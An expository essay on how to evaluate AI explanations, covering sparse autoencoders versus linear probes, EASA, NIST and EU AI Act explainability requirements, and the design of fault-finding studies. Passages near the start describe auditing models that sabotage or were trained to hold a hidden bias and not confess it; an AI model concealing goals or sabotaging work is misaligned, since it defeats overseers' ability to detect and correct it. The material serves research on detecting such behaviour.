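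The test involved one auditor and five models, and nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues rightly claim only that the audit can catch open sabotage.

### Readable features and simple probes

Sparse autoencoders promise something that most of the other tools lack, a list of what is active inside the model, in terms that people can read. At each word, a layer of a language model holds a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a sum of features:

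x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum resemble x while keeping nearly all the f values at zero, so only a few features are active at once. People then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "chemistry" or "AI regulation".

A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers label prompts, for example as harmful or harmless, and find one weight for each number in x so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The probe gives a score but no readable account of what it responds to.

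In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts of a different kind from the training prompts. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

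One possible reason is that the sum of features only approximates x. If the part it leaves out contains evidence of harmful intent, a probe can use that evidence, but a detector built from the features can't. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but a readable list of their features could also leave out most of the true ones.

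Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied tasks closer to a tester's work. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality training data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, but each apparent advantage disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the alternative.

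Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out benefits from sparse autoencoders on other tasks, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier successes. In one, sparse autoencoder features helped researchers find and remove bias in classifiers. In another, they helped researchers identify undesirable features that a preference model had learned. But each of these studies examined a single example, and they varied in how carefully they compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

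A better reply is that the DeepMind comparison tested how well methods detect a known problem, not whether they can discover an unknown one. Training a probe for harmful intent requires examples of it, so somebody must already have thought to look for it. A sparse autoencoder needs no such examples, so it could reveal a fault that nobody had suspected.

AuditBench includes a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. One version was trained on documents and given the milder form of training against confessing the behaviour. Using chat alone, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of this version. With a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance and regulation, it found the behaviour in 8. The agent did better with a simpler method that didn't involve looking inside the model. When a helper model supplied varied plain-text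 prompts for the audited model to continue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits.

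## Rules that separate explanations for operators from evidence for engineers

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that a system is safe before passengers fly with it, so the regulator must say in advance which explanations it wants and for whom. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did this for machine learning in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper tells companies what EASA expects to ask for when they apply for approval. It isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

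EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system supports a person, for example by suggesting a diversion route, but the person makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the person only monitors from a distance or plays no part. Issue 2 covers the first two levels.

### Two kinds of explainability

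Operational explainability is for the people who work with the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. It tells them how the system reached a result, in terms that suit the task. Development and post-operations explainability is for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a much more detailed view of the model.

According to EASA, developers and investigators want explanations so they can establish what causes the outputs, detect bias, and find areas where the model performs badly. Pilots and controllers want explanations that help them understand and anticipate the system's actions, and these should also help build their trust.

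EASA's distinction between operational and development explainability is almost the same as the distinction between the user's question and the tester's. It matters most for the most autonomous systems. EASA sees no need for operational explainability if an aircraft flies with no human operator, but it expects development explainability to be necessary at every level.

EASA also notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust. Such a warning would count as a failure on a trust questionnaire, even though it may be the most useful explanation the crew receives.

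### What an applicant must show

The concept paper has nineteen objectives for explainability. For some of them, EASA also describes the evidence it expects to accept.

| Objectives | What the applicant should do | Detail that EASA gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Development and post-operations** | | |
| 1–2 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, and what they need them for | Explanations should at least strengthen the input-output link and support checks for leftover bias and unintended behaviour |
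| 3 | Document methods that meet these needs | Examples for image models, including saliency maps |
| 4, 7 | Give a confidence level for the outputs and monitor it | Use measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| 5–6 | Monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits | Check the range of the inputs and their distribution |
| 8–9 | Record what the system does | Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs |
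| **Operational** | | |
| 10 | Say which outputs need explaining to the user | None |
| 11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | Users should perceive them correctly and be able to act on them |
| 12 | Make explanations relevant, so that users can judge the system's decision | Possible contents, such as goals, reasoning steps and data sources |
| 13–14 | Set the amount of detail, and let users adjust it if the system allows | Consider expertise, urgency and trust |
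| 15–16 | Decide when explanations appear, and provide more on request | Warn the crew before an action that affects the flight |
| 17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | None |
| 18–19 | Prepare users for the monitors' warnings, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time to act | None |

Several of the engineers' objectives concern monitoring, which can detect a problem without explaining any output. The hypothetical vehicle detector was tested on both forest and desert photographs, so a monitor that checked only the range of inputs would accept every desert photograph. But desert photographs made up 10% of the test set and 50% of the photographs from the customer's region. A monitor that also checked the distribution of inputs would detect this difference and could warn that the 94.2% accuracy figure no longer applied.

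The recordings are for investigators as well as routine monitoring. They have to show when cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may require recording voices or images of a workstation. An aircraft also needs a crashworthy memory. With the original inputs, engineers could rerun the system after an accident, changing one input at a time to see which change alters the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with chest X-rays. EASA does not ask for this experiment, but its recording requirements would make it possible.

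### Can the crew judge the system's decision?

Objective 12 is the most demanding of EASA's operational objectives because it requires that users be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate. Fok and Weld made a similar argument, that explanations improve decisions only if they let people check the answer.

Some of what EASA suggests including in explanations would help with checking. EASA gives the example of two pilots who each need to know which weather source the other used. If a system recommends diverting to a certain airport and shows the weather report it relied on, the crew can compare that report with a newer one. They can't do this if the system shows only that weather contributed 35% to its decision and runway length 40%.

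A list of contents still doesn't prove that crews can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An applicant could test this by giving crews both right and wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many of each they accept. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that applicants shouldn't assume crews can tell the difference.

EASA's advice on how detailed explanations should be is mostly sensible. Novices may need more detail than experts, and in an emergency an explanation may have to wait until afterwards. But EASA also links detail to trust, because users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation. That is probably true, but it is a poor reason to shorten the explanation, because a crew that trusts the system too much has the most to gain from seeing evidence against its recommendation.

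The objective on validity is a single sentence that neither defines validity nor suggests a test for it. Presumably a valid explanation has to be at least as faithful as the task requires. The lack of a definition and a test is the most serious weakness in the guidance for operators, because EASA allows applicants to reuse the engineers' explanation methods in the cockpit. These methods include saliency maps, some of which barely depend on what the model has learned, even though pilots might find them perfectly clear.

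### Learning assurance comes first

EASA treats explanations as secondary to what it calls learning assurance. This is the planned, systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements, copes with new data and withstands disturbances.

Aviation engineers already trace each part of ordinary software's code back to a written requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies that would have to apply for approval, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this doesn't work for neural networks. Nobody can read a requirement in a network's weights. Engineers also normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but every input to a network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

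Learning assurance therefore concentrates on the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must choose suitable performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also put a quantified bound on how well its performance carries over to new data, but none of these steps requires the model to produce explanations.

EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, and says that explainability is impractical without confidence in the model's performance. This makes sense for the crew, who gain little from a clear account of an unreliable system, but less sense for developers, who may need an explanation to find out why a model is unreliable. EASA partly recognises this, since it also expects explanations for engineers to support learning assurance, for example by revealing bias.

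The hardest thing EASA wants from these explanations is help showing that a system has no unintended behaviour. An explanation can reveal that a runway detector relies on the colour of the grass, but engineers who see nothing odd in 500 saliency maps have much weaker evidence that no such fault exists. In the StarCraft experiment, even people who used the review procedure missed most of the known faults.

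EASA calls its examples illustrative and doesn't claim that the methods are ready. It has a separate category of safety measures for the risk that remains when engineers can't open the "black box" far enough.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

For very low failure rates, the 3/n bound rules out skipping the explanations and testing the system until the evidence is good enough.

Take an illustrative target of one failure in a billion flight hours, and count hours instead of trials. If the failure rate is constant and the system flies for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. To bring it down to the target, engineers need

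T = 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 300,000 hours annually, so the test would take 10,000 years. One failure-free year with this fleet gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the target. If the developers retrain the model, they have to start again or show that the earlier hours still count. Simulators can supply hours much faster, but the bound applies to simulated flights, and someone has to show that real flights resemble them.

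Explanations can't close a gap of that size by themselves. If many small faults contribute equally to the failure rate, and an explanation method lets engineers find and remove 90% of them, the failure rate would fall only tenfold. Even that would be an extraordinary success by the standards of the experiments so far.

A backup can do more. If the AI system fails once in 100,000 hours, and an independent conventional monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures, the combined rate is

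10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Engineers could support the monitor's figure with 30,000 trials in which it catches every failure, a large but feasible number. However, the calculation assumes that the AI system and the monitor fail independently. If fog confuses the AI system's camera and also blinds the monitor, both may fail together much more often than calculated. An explanation might help here, because an engineer who knows what the AI system relies on can look for conditions that would make both fail, and then test both systems under those conditions.

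EASA will initially reject applications in which the machine learning component includes items at the two most critical assurance levels for airborne systems, A and B. It also doesn't allow applicants to lower the assurance level of an item inside that component, so a backup would probably have to be outside the component to earn any credit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The company chose it because a bad suggestion would do little harm. Collins described the network, its intended conditions and its training to the FAA, and provided test results. The FAA agreed on a way to certify the function. The main items that Bezzecchi and colleagues list do not include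 explanations of single suggestions for the pilot, which seems reasonable for advice that a pilot can safely ignore.

### Does the split survive in the proposed rules?

EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 and lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the rulemaking group.

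In September 2026, EASA (2026) still called the rules a proposal when it described its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. In June, EASA (2026) had published a proposed third issue of its guidance, the concept paper, and asked for comments by 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

In the September account, EASA gives "transparency and explainability" as one theme, covering the information that users, organisations and authorities need. AI assurance is another theme, which includes verification and validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring. Explanations therefore remain separate from the evidence of reliability, but the account doesn't mention the earlier distinction between explanations for the crew and explanations for engineers.

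The distinction may well survive in the detailed rules. The September account is a short summary, and EASA specified in its terms of reference that the rulemaking would build on Issue 2. If the distinction disappeared, an applicant might try to meet both needs with one display, and a display simple enough for a busy cockpit would probably leave out information an accident investigator would want.

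Under EASA's guidance, a software tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on those outputs in safety work without such a check, the tool must be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. EASA doesn't apply this rule to explanation software, but it would be a good rule there too. When engineers use a saliency map to decide where to test next, the tool that produced it would need no qualification, because they check its suggestion by running the test. The tool would need extensive qualification if an applicant submitted the map as proof that the model ignores the background.

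### Three articles of the AI Act

EASA is responding to the section of the AI Act that contains both Article 13, on transparency, and Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. The Act sets these duties for "high-risk" systems. They apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take the duties into account.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must meet both requirements, and neither clear explanations nor good test scores are enough on their own.

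The instructions for use connect the two articles. Article 13 requires them to state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The vehicle detector's provider would therefore have to tell the customer that accuracy falls to 60% in the desert. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the features of the system that help explain its output, but Article 13 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation.

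Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not AI in aircraft.

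The recipient of an explanation can judge whether it is clear and meaningful, but not whether it is faithful to how the model made its decision. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was too low, when the model had relied on her postcode. She might find the explanation clear, spend a year earning more, and be refused again. Discovering the error requires running the model again with a different postcode and the same income, which a bank or an auditor can do but an applicant can't.

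The high-risk duties in Articles 13 and 15 will apply later than the EU first planned. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force and moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Defence testing and NIST's four principles

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems also treated the operator's understanding and the tester's evidence as separate requirements. It called for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give transparent feedback on the system's status. It also required rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, which developers must complete however well operators understand the interface.

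The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Defense Department project that supplies software for testing AI models, includes saliency software from XAITK, the public toolkit of DARPA's explainable AI programme. Including it is sensible as long as testers treat the saliency maps as leads to investigate. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also leaned towards engineers' needs by calling for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

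NIST, the US standards institute, went further than EASA in separating whether an explanation is clear from whether it is true. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it says that a system should give reasons for its outputs, make those reasons meaningful to their audience, correctly reflect in them how it produced the output, and operate only within its limits. NIST calls the third principle explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the system's decisions, since an explanation can be true or false whether or not the decision is right.

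EASA's objectives on clarity and relevance correspond to NIST's second principle, and its monitoring objectives correspond to the fourth. EASA's one sentence on validity is the nearest equivalent to the third.

NIST proposed different ways to measure meaningfulness and explanation accuracy, but neither was a finished test. Meaningfulness depends on who receives the explanation and can change as that person gains experience, so NIST wanted measurement procedures that adapt to different audiences. For explanation accuracy, it looked to performance metrics that researchers were still developing, unlike the established metrics for decisions. NIST also recognised that a more detailed explanation can be more accurate but less accessible to some readers. It set no threshold for how much accuracy an explanation may give up to be understood.

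## Designing an evaluation that measures both uses

EASA and NIST both want explanations to be true as well as clear, but neither provides a finished test for this, so developers have to look for one in published research. Reviews of that research show that most of it does not measure both qualities.

In February 2025, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of research papers on recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films or products and often come with explanations. CSET studied published papers because developers' own evaluations are not always public. It found five evaluation approaches: case studies, comparisons, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. The papers strongly favoured checks of "system correctness", meaning that a system is built to the researchers' specification, over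 checks of "system effectiveness", meaning that it works as intended in the real world. CSET cautions that other research areas may differ.

System correctness is close to verification, but it is not the same as reliability. Suppose the specification for the vehicle detector's explanation tool requires the tool to mark one region of each photograph within a second. A tool that always outlines the vehicle would meet this specification, but an engineer couldn't learn from that how often the detector fails in the desert.

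Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined how often researchers test explanations on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. A second search, for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, narrowed these to 253. Three people scored each paper and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

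Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%. The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because the second search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not accept "study" as the second word, so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". In response to doubts about their search, Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%.

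Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, give a better estimate for leading conferences because they reviewed every paper in their sample. They examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved domain experts, so only about one paper in twenty tested its method on the people who might use it at work.

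Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one property, often plausibility. Nauta and colleagues excluded from their review work that used explanations to investigate a model, for example to find out whether it was biased. That was reasonable for a review of explanation quality, but it means the figures don't show how often researchers test whether explanations reveal faults.

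The quality of the user studies matters too. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers they reviewed did not report how many people took part, and that some relied on two or three experts. Many asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether people thought the method was explainable.

### Three levels of evaluation

A developer designing a better evaluation has to decide how realistic it should be. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels in 2017, and researchers still use them widely.

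| Level | Who does what | Example with the vehicle detector | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts do the real task | Test engineers decide whether to release the detector | Slow and expensive |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Online workers judge which of two detectors relies on backgrounds | Weak evidence about specialised work |
| Functionally grounded | Software measures a stand-in for quality, without people | A program replaces the background and checks whether the heat map had marked it | May miss whether the explanation helps anyone |

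According to Nauta and colleagues, Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that measures that don't involve people work best once user studies have shown that people can understand the kind of model being evaluated.

The three levels describe how realistic a study is but don't specify its purpose. If soldiers in real trucks rated how satisfying they found the neat outline, the study would be at the most realistic level, but it wouldn't show where the detector fails. Researchers can also run a fault-finding test at any of the levels.

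In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) sort evaluations by what they measure: the explanation itself, people's understanding, or the final goal, such as trust or debugging. They point out that measuring only the goal gives little guidance when a method fails. If testers with a heat map find no faults, the map may have been inaccurate, or the testers may have misread it. The developer needs to measure the explanation and people's understanding of it to know which problem to fix.

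### Testing the method and its presentation separately

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose testing the technical part of an explanation system separately from its presentation. Algorithmic checks would test the algorithm that extracts information from the model, and user studies would test the displays and conversations that convey this information to people. Sokol and Vogt compare this with software testing, where engineers check components individually, then in groups, then as a complete system, and finally against the users' needs.

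In *Explainability in Focus*, a report from a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before running user studies on it. Their main reason is that an incorrect explanation that people understand and believe can do harm, whereas a correct one that nobody understands wastes effort.

Separate tests also save money, because a developer who puts a better algorithm behind a familiar type of heat map could check the algorithm and skip the user study. But Sokol and Vogt go too far when they apply this to counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. They say researchers have already tested this type thoroughly with people, so a new method needs only technical checks. Yet they also argue that results from users tend not to carry over to other settings. A loan applicant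 may understand that £2,000 more income would have changed the bank's answer, but that is no evidence that an engineer can use such explanations to find a fault in the system.

Evaluators therefore still have to test the whole arrangement in the setting where people will use it. In the StarCraft experiment, recall with the same diagram was nearly three times as high when people followed the After-Action Review for AI procedure as when they didn't.

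### One person may need both kinds of explanation

Giving operators one tool and engineers another may not keep the two uses apart, because interviews suggest that job titles are a poor guide to which use a person needs. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023, *Explainable AI*) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had experience in more than one role.

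One participant had been both an end user and a software developer, and sometimes had to present a tool's answer to a commander. This participant would change one input at a time to see what else changed, compare the answer with a separate analysis, and refuse to use a tool they still didn't understand. Presenting the answer requires an explanation the commander can follow, and changing the inputs is a form of testing. Another participant could not design a usability test for operators without knowing how the system worked.

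Hoffman and colleagues used the interviews to compile a list of what each role wants. End users want explanations that satisfy them and match how the system works, as well as help with troubleshooting. System evaluators want information that helps them design performance tests, and access to the developers when the system does something bizarre. Trainers want a rich collection of edge cases so they can teach users to notice when the system is approaching its limits.

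Hoffman and colleagues did not test whether granting these wishes would help anyone find faults. Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. But the overlap between roles is a good reason to design an evaluation around decisions instead of job titles.

### State the decision and choose the groups

An evaluation for both uses can take most of its parts from the experiments already described. The evaluators first list the decisions that the explanation must support. For the vehicle detector, an operator decides whether to accept a single output, and an engineer decides whether to release the detector in the half-desert region, where the customer will tolerate errors on 10% of photographs.

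Each decision needs its own task. Operators see a mixture of right and wrong outputs, and the evaluators count how many of each the operators accept. Engineers receive the whole detector and look for faults. Someone who does both jobs can do both tasks, with a different detector in each.

The evaluators then randomly assign participants to three groups. One sees the real explanations and another sees none. The group without explanations gets the same detector, the same amount of time and the usual testing tools, because an engineer without a heat map would still run photographs through the detector and sort the errors.

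The third group sees an uninformative explanation, such as an edge detector's picture in the same colours and layout as the real heat map. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) also compares useful explanations with empty ones, to examine whether satisfaction ratings differ between them. Suppose that testers find two faults on average without explanations, four with the edge detector's pictures and five with the real maps. Two of the three extra faults found with the real maps would then come from having any picture to look at, perhaps because people study the photographs for longer.

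The uninformative version has to look professional, because almost any method could beat a poorly written one. Suh and colleagues describe papers that compared a new explanation with one containing grammatical errors or flawed logic.

### Plant the faults and score the reports

Next, the evaluators plant faults in some of the detectors but not in others. They use several kinds of fault, because saliency maps may reveal a fault that involves a suspicious object but miss one that involves a blurred background. They also confirm that each fault affects the detector's behavior, as the builders of planted-fault benchmarks do.

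Testers know that a detector may have faults, but not how many or what kind. This matters because explanations in earlier experiments worked best when people already knew what to look for. Each tester sees a given fault only once, because they would remember it when trying another tool.

Before the experiment, the evaluators write down what a report must contain to count as correct. "It fails in the desert" might earn half a point and "it depends on forest tracks" a full point. Judges score the reports without knowing which group wrote them. The evaluators then measure recall, precision, hours spent and the number of false reports about the sound detectors. The hours matter because a tool might double recall by making people work twice as long.

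A report that matches no planted fault may still be correct, because the detector may also have natural faults. The evaluators should investigate such reports before counting them against a tester's precision.

### Predict failures and check them on fresh data

Recall measures how well people find the planted faults, but an engineer also needs to know how often the detector will fail in use. Testers should therefore name the conditions in which they expect the detector to do badly and predict its accuracy there. The evaluators record these predictions before collecting new photographs in those conditions.

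Suppose a tester predicts 60% accuracy in the desert, and the detector gets 58 of 100 new desert photographs right. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result fits the prediction and is far below the 90% the customer needs. The evaluators also collect photographs from conditions that nobody named. Without these, a tester who predicted failure everywhere would seem perceptive whenever the detector was poor.

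The photographs have to be new because a search through the old ones can turn up patterns that are due to chance. A tester might check 20 groups of photographs in which the detector has no special weakness. If each group has a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A real weakness should show up again in the new photographs, but an accidental pattern usually will not.

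This step credits correct predictions of natural faults as well as planted ones. It also produces failure rates for named conditions, but the evaluators still need a random sample of photographs from the whole region to estimate its overall failure rate.

### Record satisfaction separately

Participants fill in a satisfaction scale after finishing their tasks and before learning their scores. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand, to detect misplaced confidence. Testers could estimate how many faults they missed, and operators could estimate the detector's accuracy. Evaluators can then compare both estimates with the true figures.

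The satisfaction score should stay out of any combined total. An invented comparison of two explanation tools shows why. A separate team of ten engineers uses each tool to look for the same ten planted faults, and each team submits a joint set of reports.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction | 4.3 out of 5 | 3.4 out of 5 |
| Planted faults revealed | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Recall | 2/10 = 20% | 7/10 = 70% |

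Tool B also leads to three false reports. Its precision is therefore

7 / (7 + 3) = 70%

B's precision equals its recall only because there are ten faults and ten reports. A's precision depends on its number of false reports, which the example does not give, but even perfect precision would not make up for eight missed faults.

The company would choose A to give people an explanation they like, and B to find faults before release. Checking B's ten reports at four hours each takes 40 hours, or just under six hours for each real fault. That is a small effort compared with the consequences of releasing a detector that fails in the desert.

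A combined score would hide this choice, because the winner depends on the weights someone chose for satisfaction and recall. Satisfaction is 86% of the maximum for A and 68% for B. If satisfaction and recall count equally, B wins by 69% to 53%. If satisfaction counts for four fifths of the total, A wins by about 73% to 68%.

Neither column shows which tool would help an operator decide whether to accept a single output, so the company needs the results of the operators' task. If people using A accept more of the detector's wrong outputs than people without explanations do, the company shouldn't put A in the truck, however much its users like it.

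Ten faults are also too few for a firm ranking. Suppose B revealed both of A's faults and five more. If the tools were equally good, and each of those five faults was equally likely to be revealed by A alone or B alone, the same tool would reveal all five about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The company could reasonably pick B for its own tests on this evidence, but showing that B is generally better would require more faults and more teams.

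### Cost and scarce experts

Such an evaluation costs far more than a questionnaire. The cheapest way to reduce the cost is to screen the tools with software first. Suppose five tools are available, and two of them draw nearly the same map as before when the evaluators replace the detector's weights with random ones. Evaluators can drop those two without recruiting engineers to test them. Lay people can then try the remaining three on a simplified task, and experts need to test only the best. This screening may eliminate some useful tools in the early rounds. Evaluators can also reuse the faulty detectors with new participants if they keep the answers secret. For a product whose errors do little harm, a few planted faults and a short trial may be enough.

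Expert testers are scarce whatever the budget, but each can examine several detectors. Six engineers who examine four detectors each produce 24 sets of reports, although these provide less evidence than sets from 24 different people, because one unusually good engineer would affect four of them. Lay people can replace experts when a fault, such as a copyright mark, is easy to recognise, but Sokol and Vogt warn that realistic evaluations can give very different results from simplified ones.

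Researchers have also proposed using language models in place of human participants. Sokol and Vogt doubt that this will produce meaningful results, because real settings are too varied. Their doubt is well founded when a model imitates a radiologist or a soldier, but less so when an AI agent will do the testing, as in AuditBench, because the agent is then the real user of the tool.

### Artificial faults

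High recall on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding known natural faults to the test. Many developers keep old versions of their systems and records of the faults they later repaired, so a tester who has never seen the records can search those versions for the same faults. These cases may still be too easy, because they include only faults that somebody has already found.

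Two independent testers can provide a rough estimate of the number of natural faults when nobody has a list of them. Suppose one finds eight real faults and the other finds six, with four in common. The second tester found half of the first tester's eight faults. If they also found half of all faults, their six suggest a total of twelve. Together the testers found ten different faults, so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both testers are likely to miss the hardest faults. Checking the predictions on fresh photographs is a better safeguard, because it measures the detector's actual failures and doesn't depend on anyone's list.

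### Explanations that nobody reads

The best argument for considering satisfaction in a fault-finding test is that people can't find faults using an explanation they haven't read. One of Hoffman's participants said that people abandon a system if they can't work out how to use it within ten minutes without training. Engineers might ignore tool B for the same reason.

The evaluation can measure this if testers are free to ignore the tool and the evaluators average over everyone who was offered it. Suppose half the engineers open B and find seven of the ten faults each, while the other half ignore it and find two each. The average is then 4.5 faults, which is a fairer estimate of B's value in practice than the seven found by engineers who opened it.

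Low satisfaction can then help explain a disappointing average. If engineers rate B as confusing and seldom open it, its developers can improve the display or train people to use it, without changing the algorithm. They should repeat the fault-finding test afterward, because a simpler display may attract more readers but omit the detail that revealed the faults.
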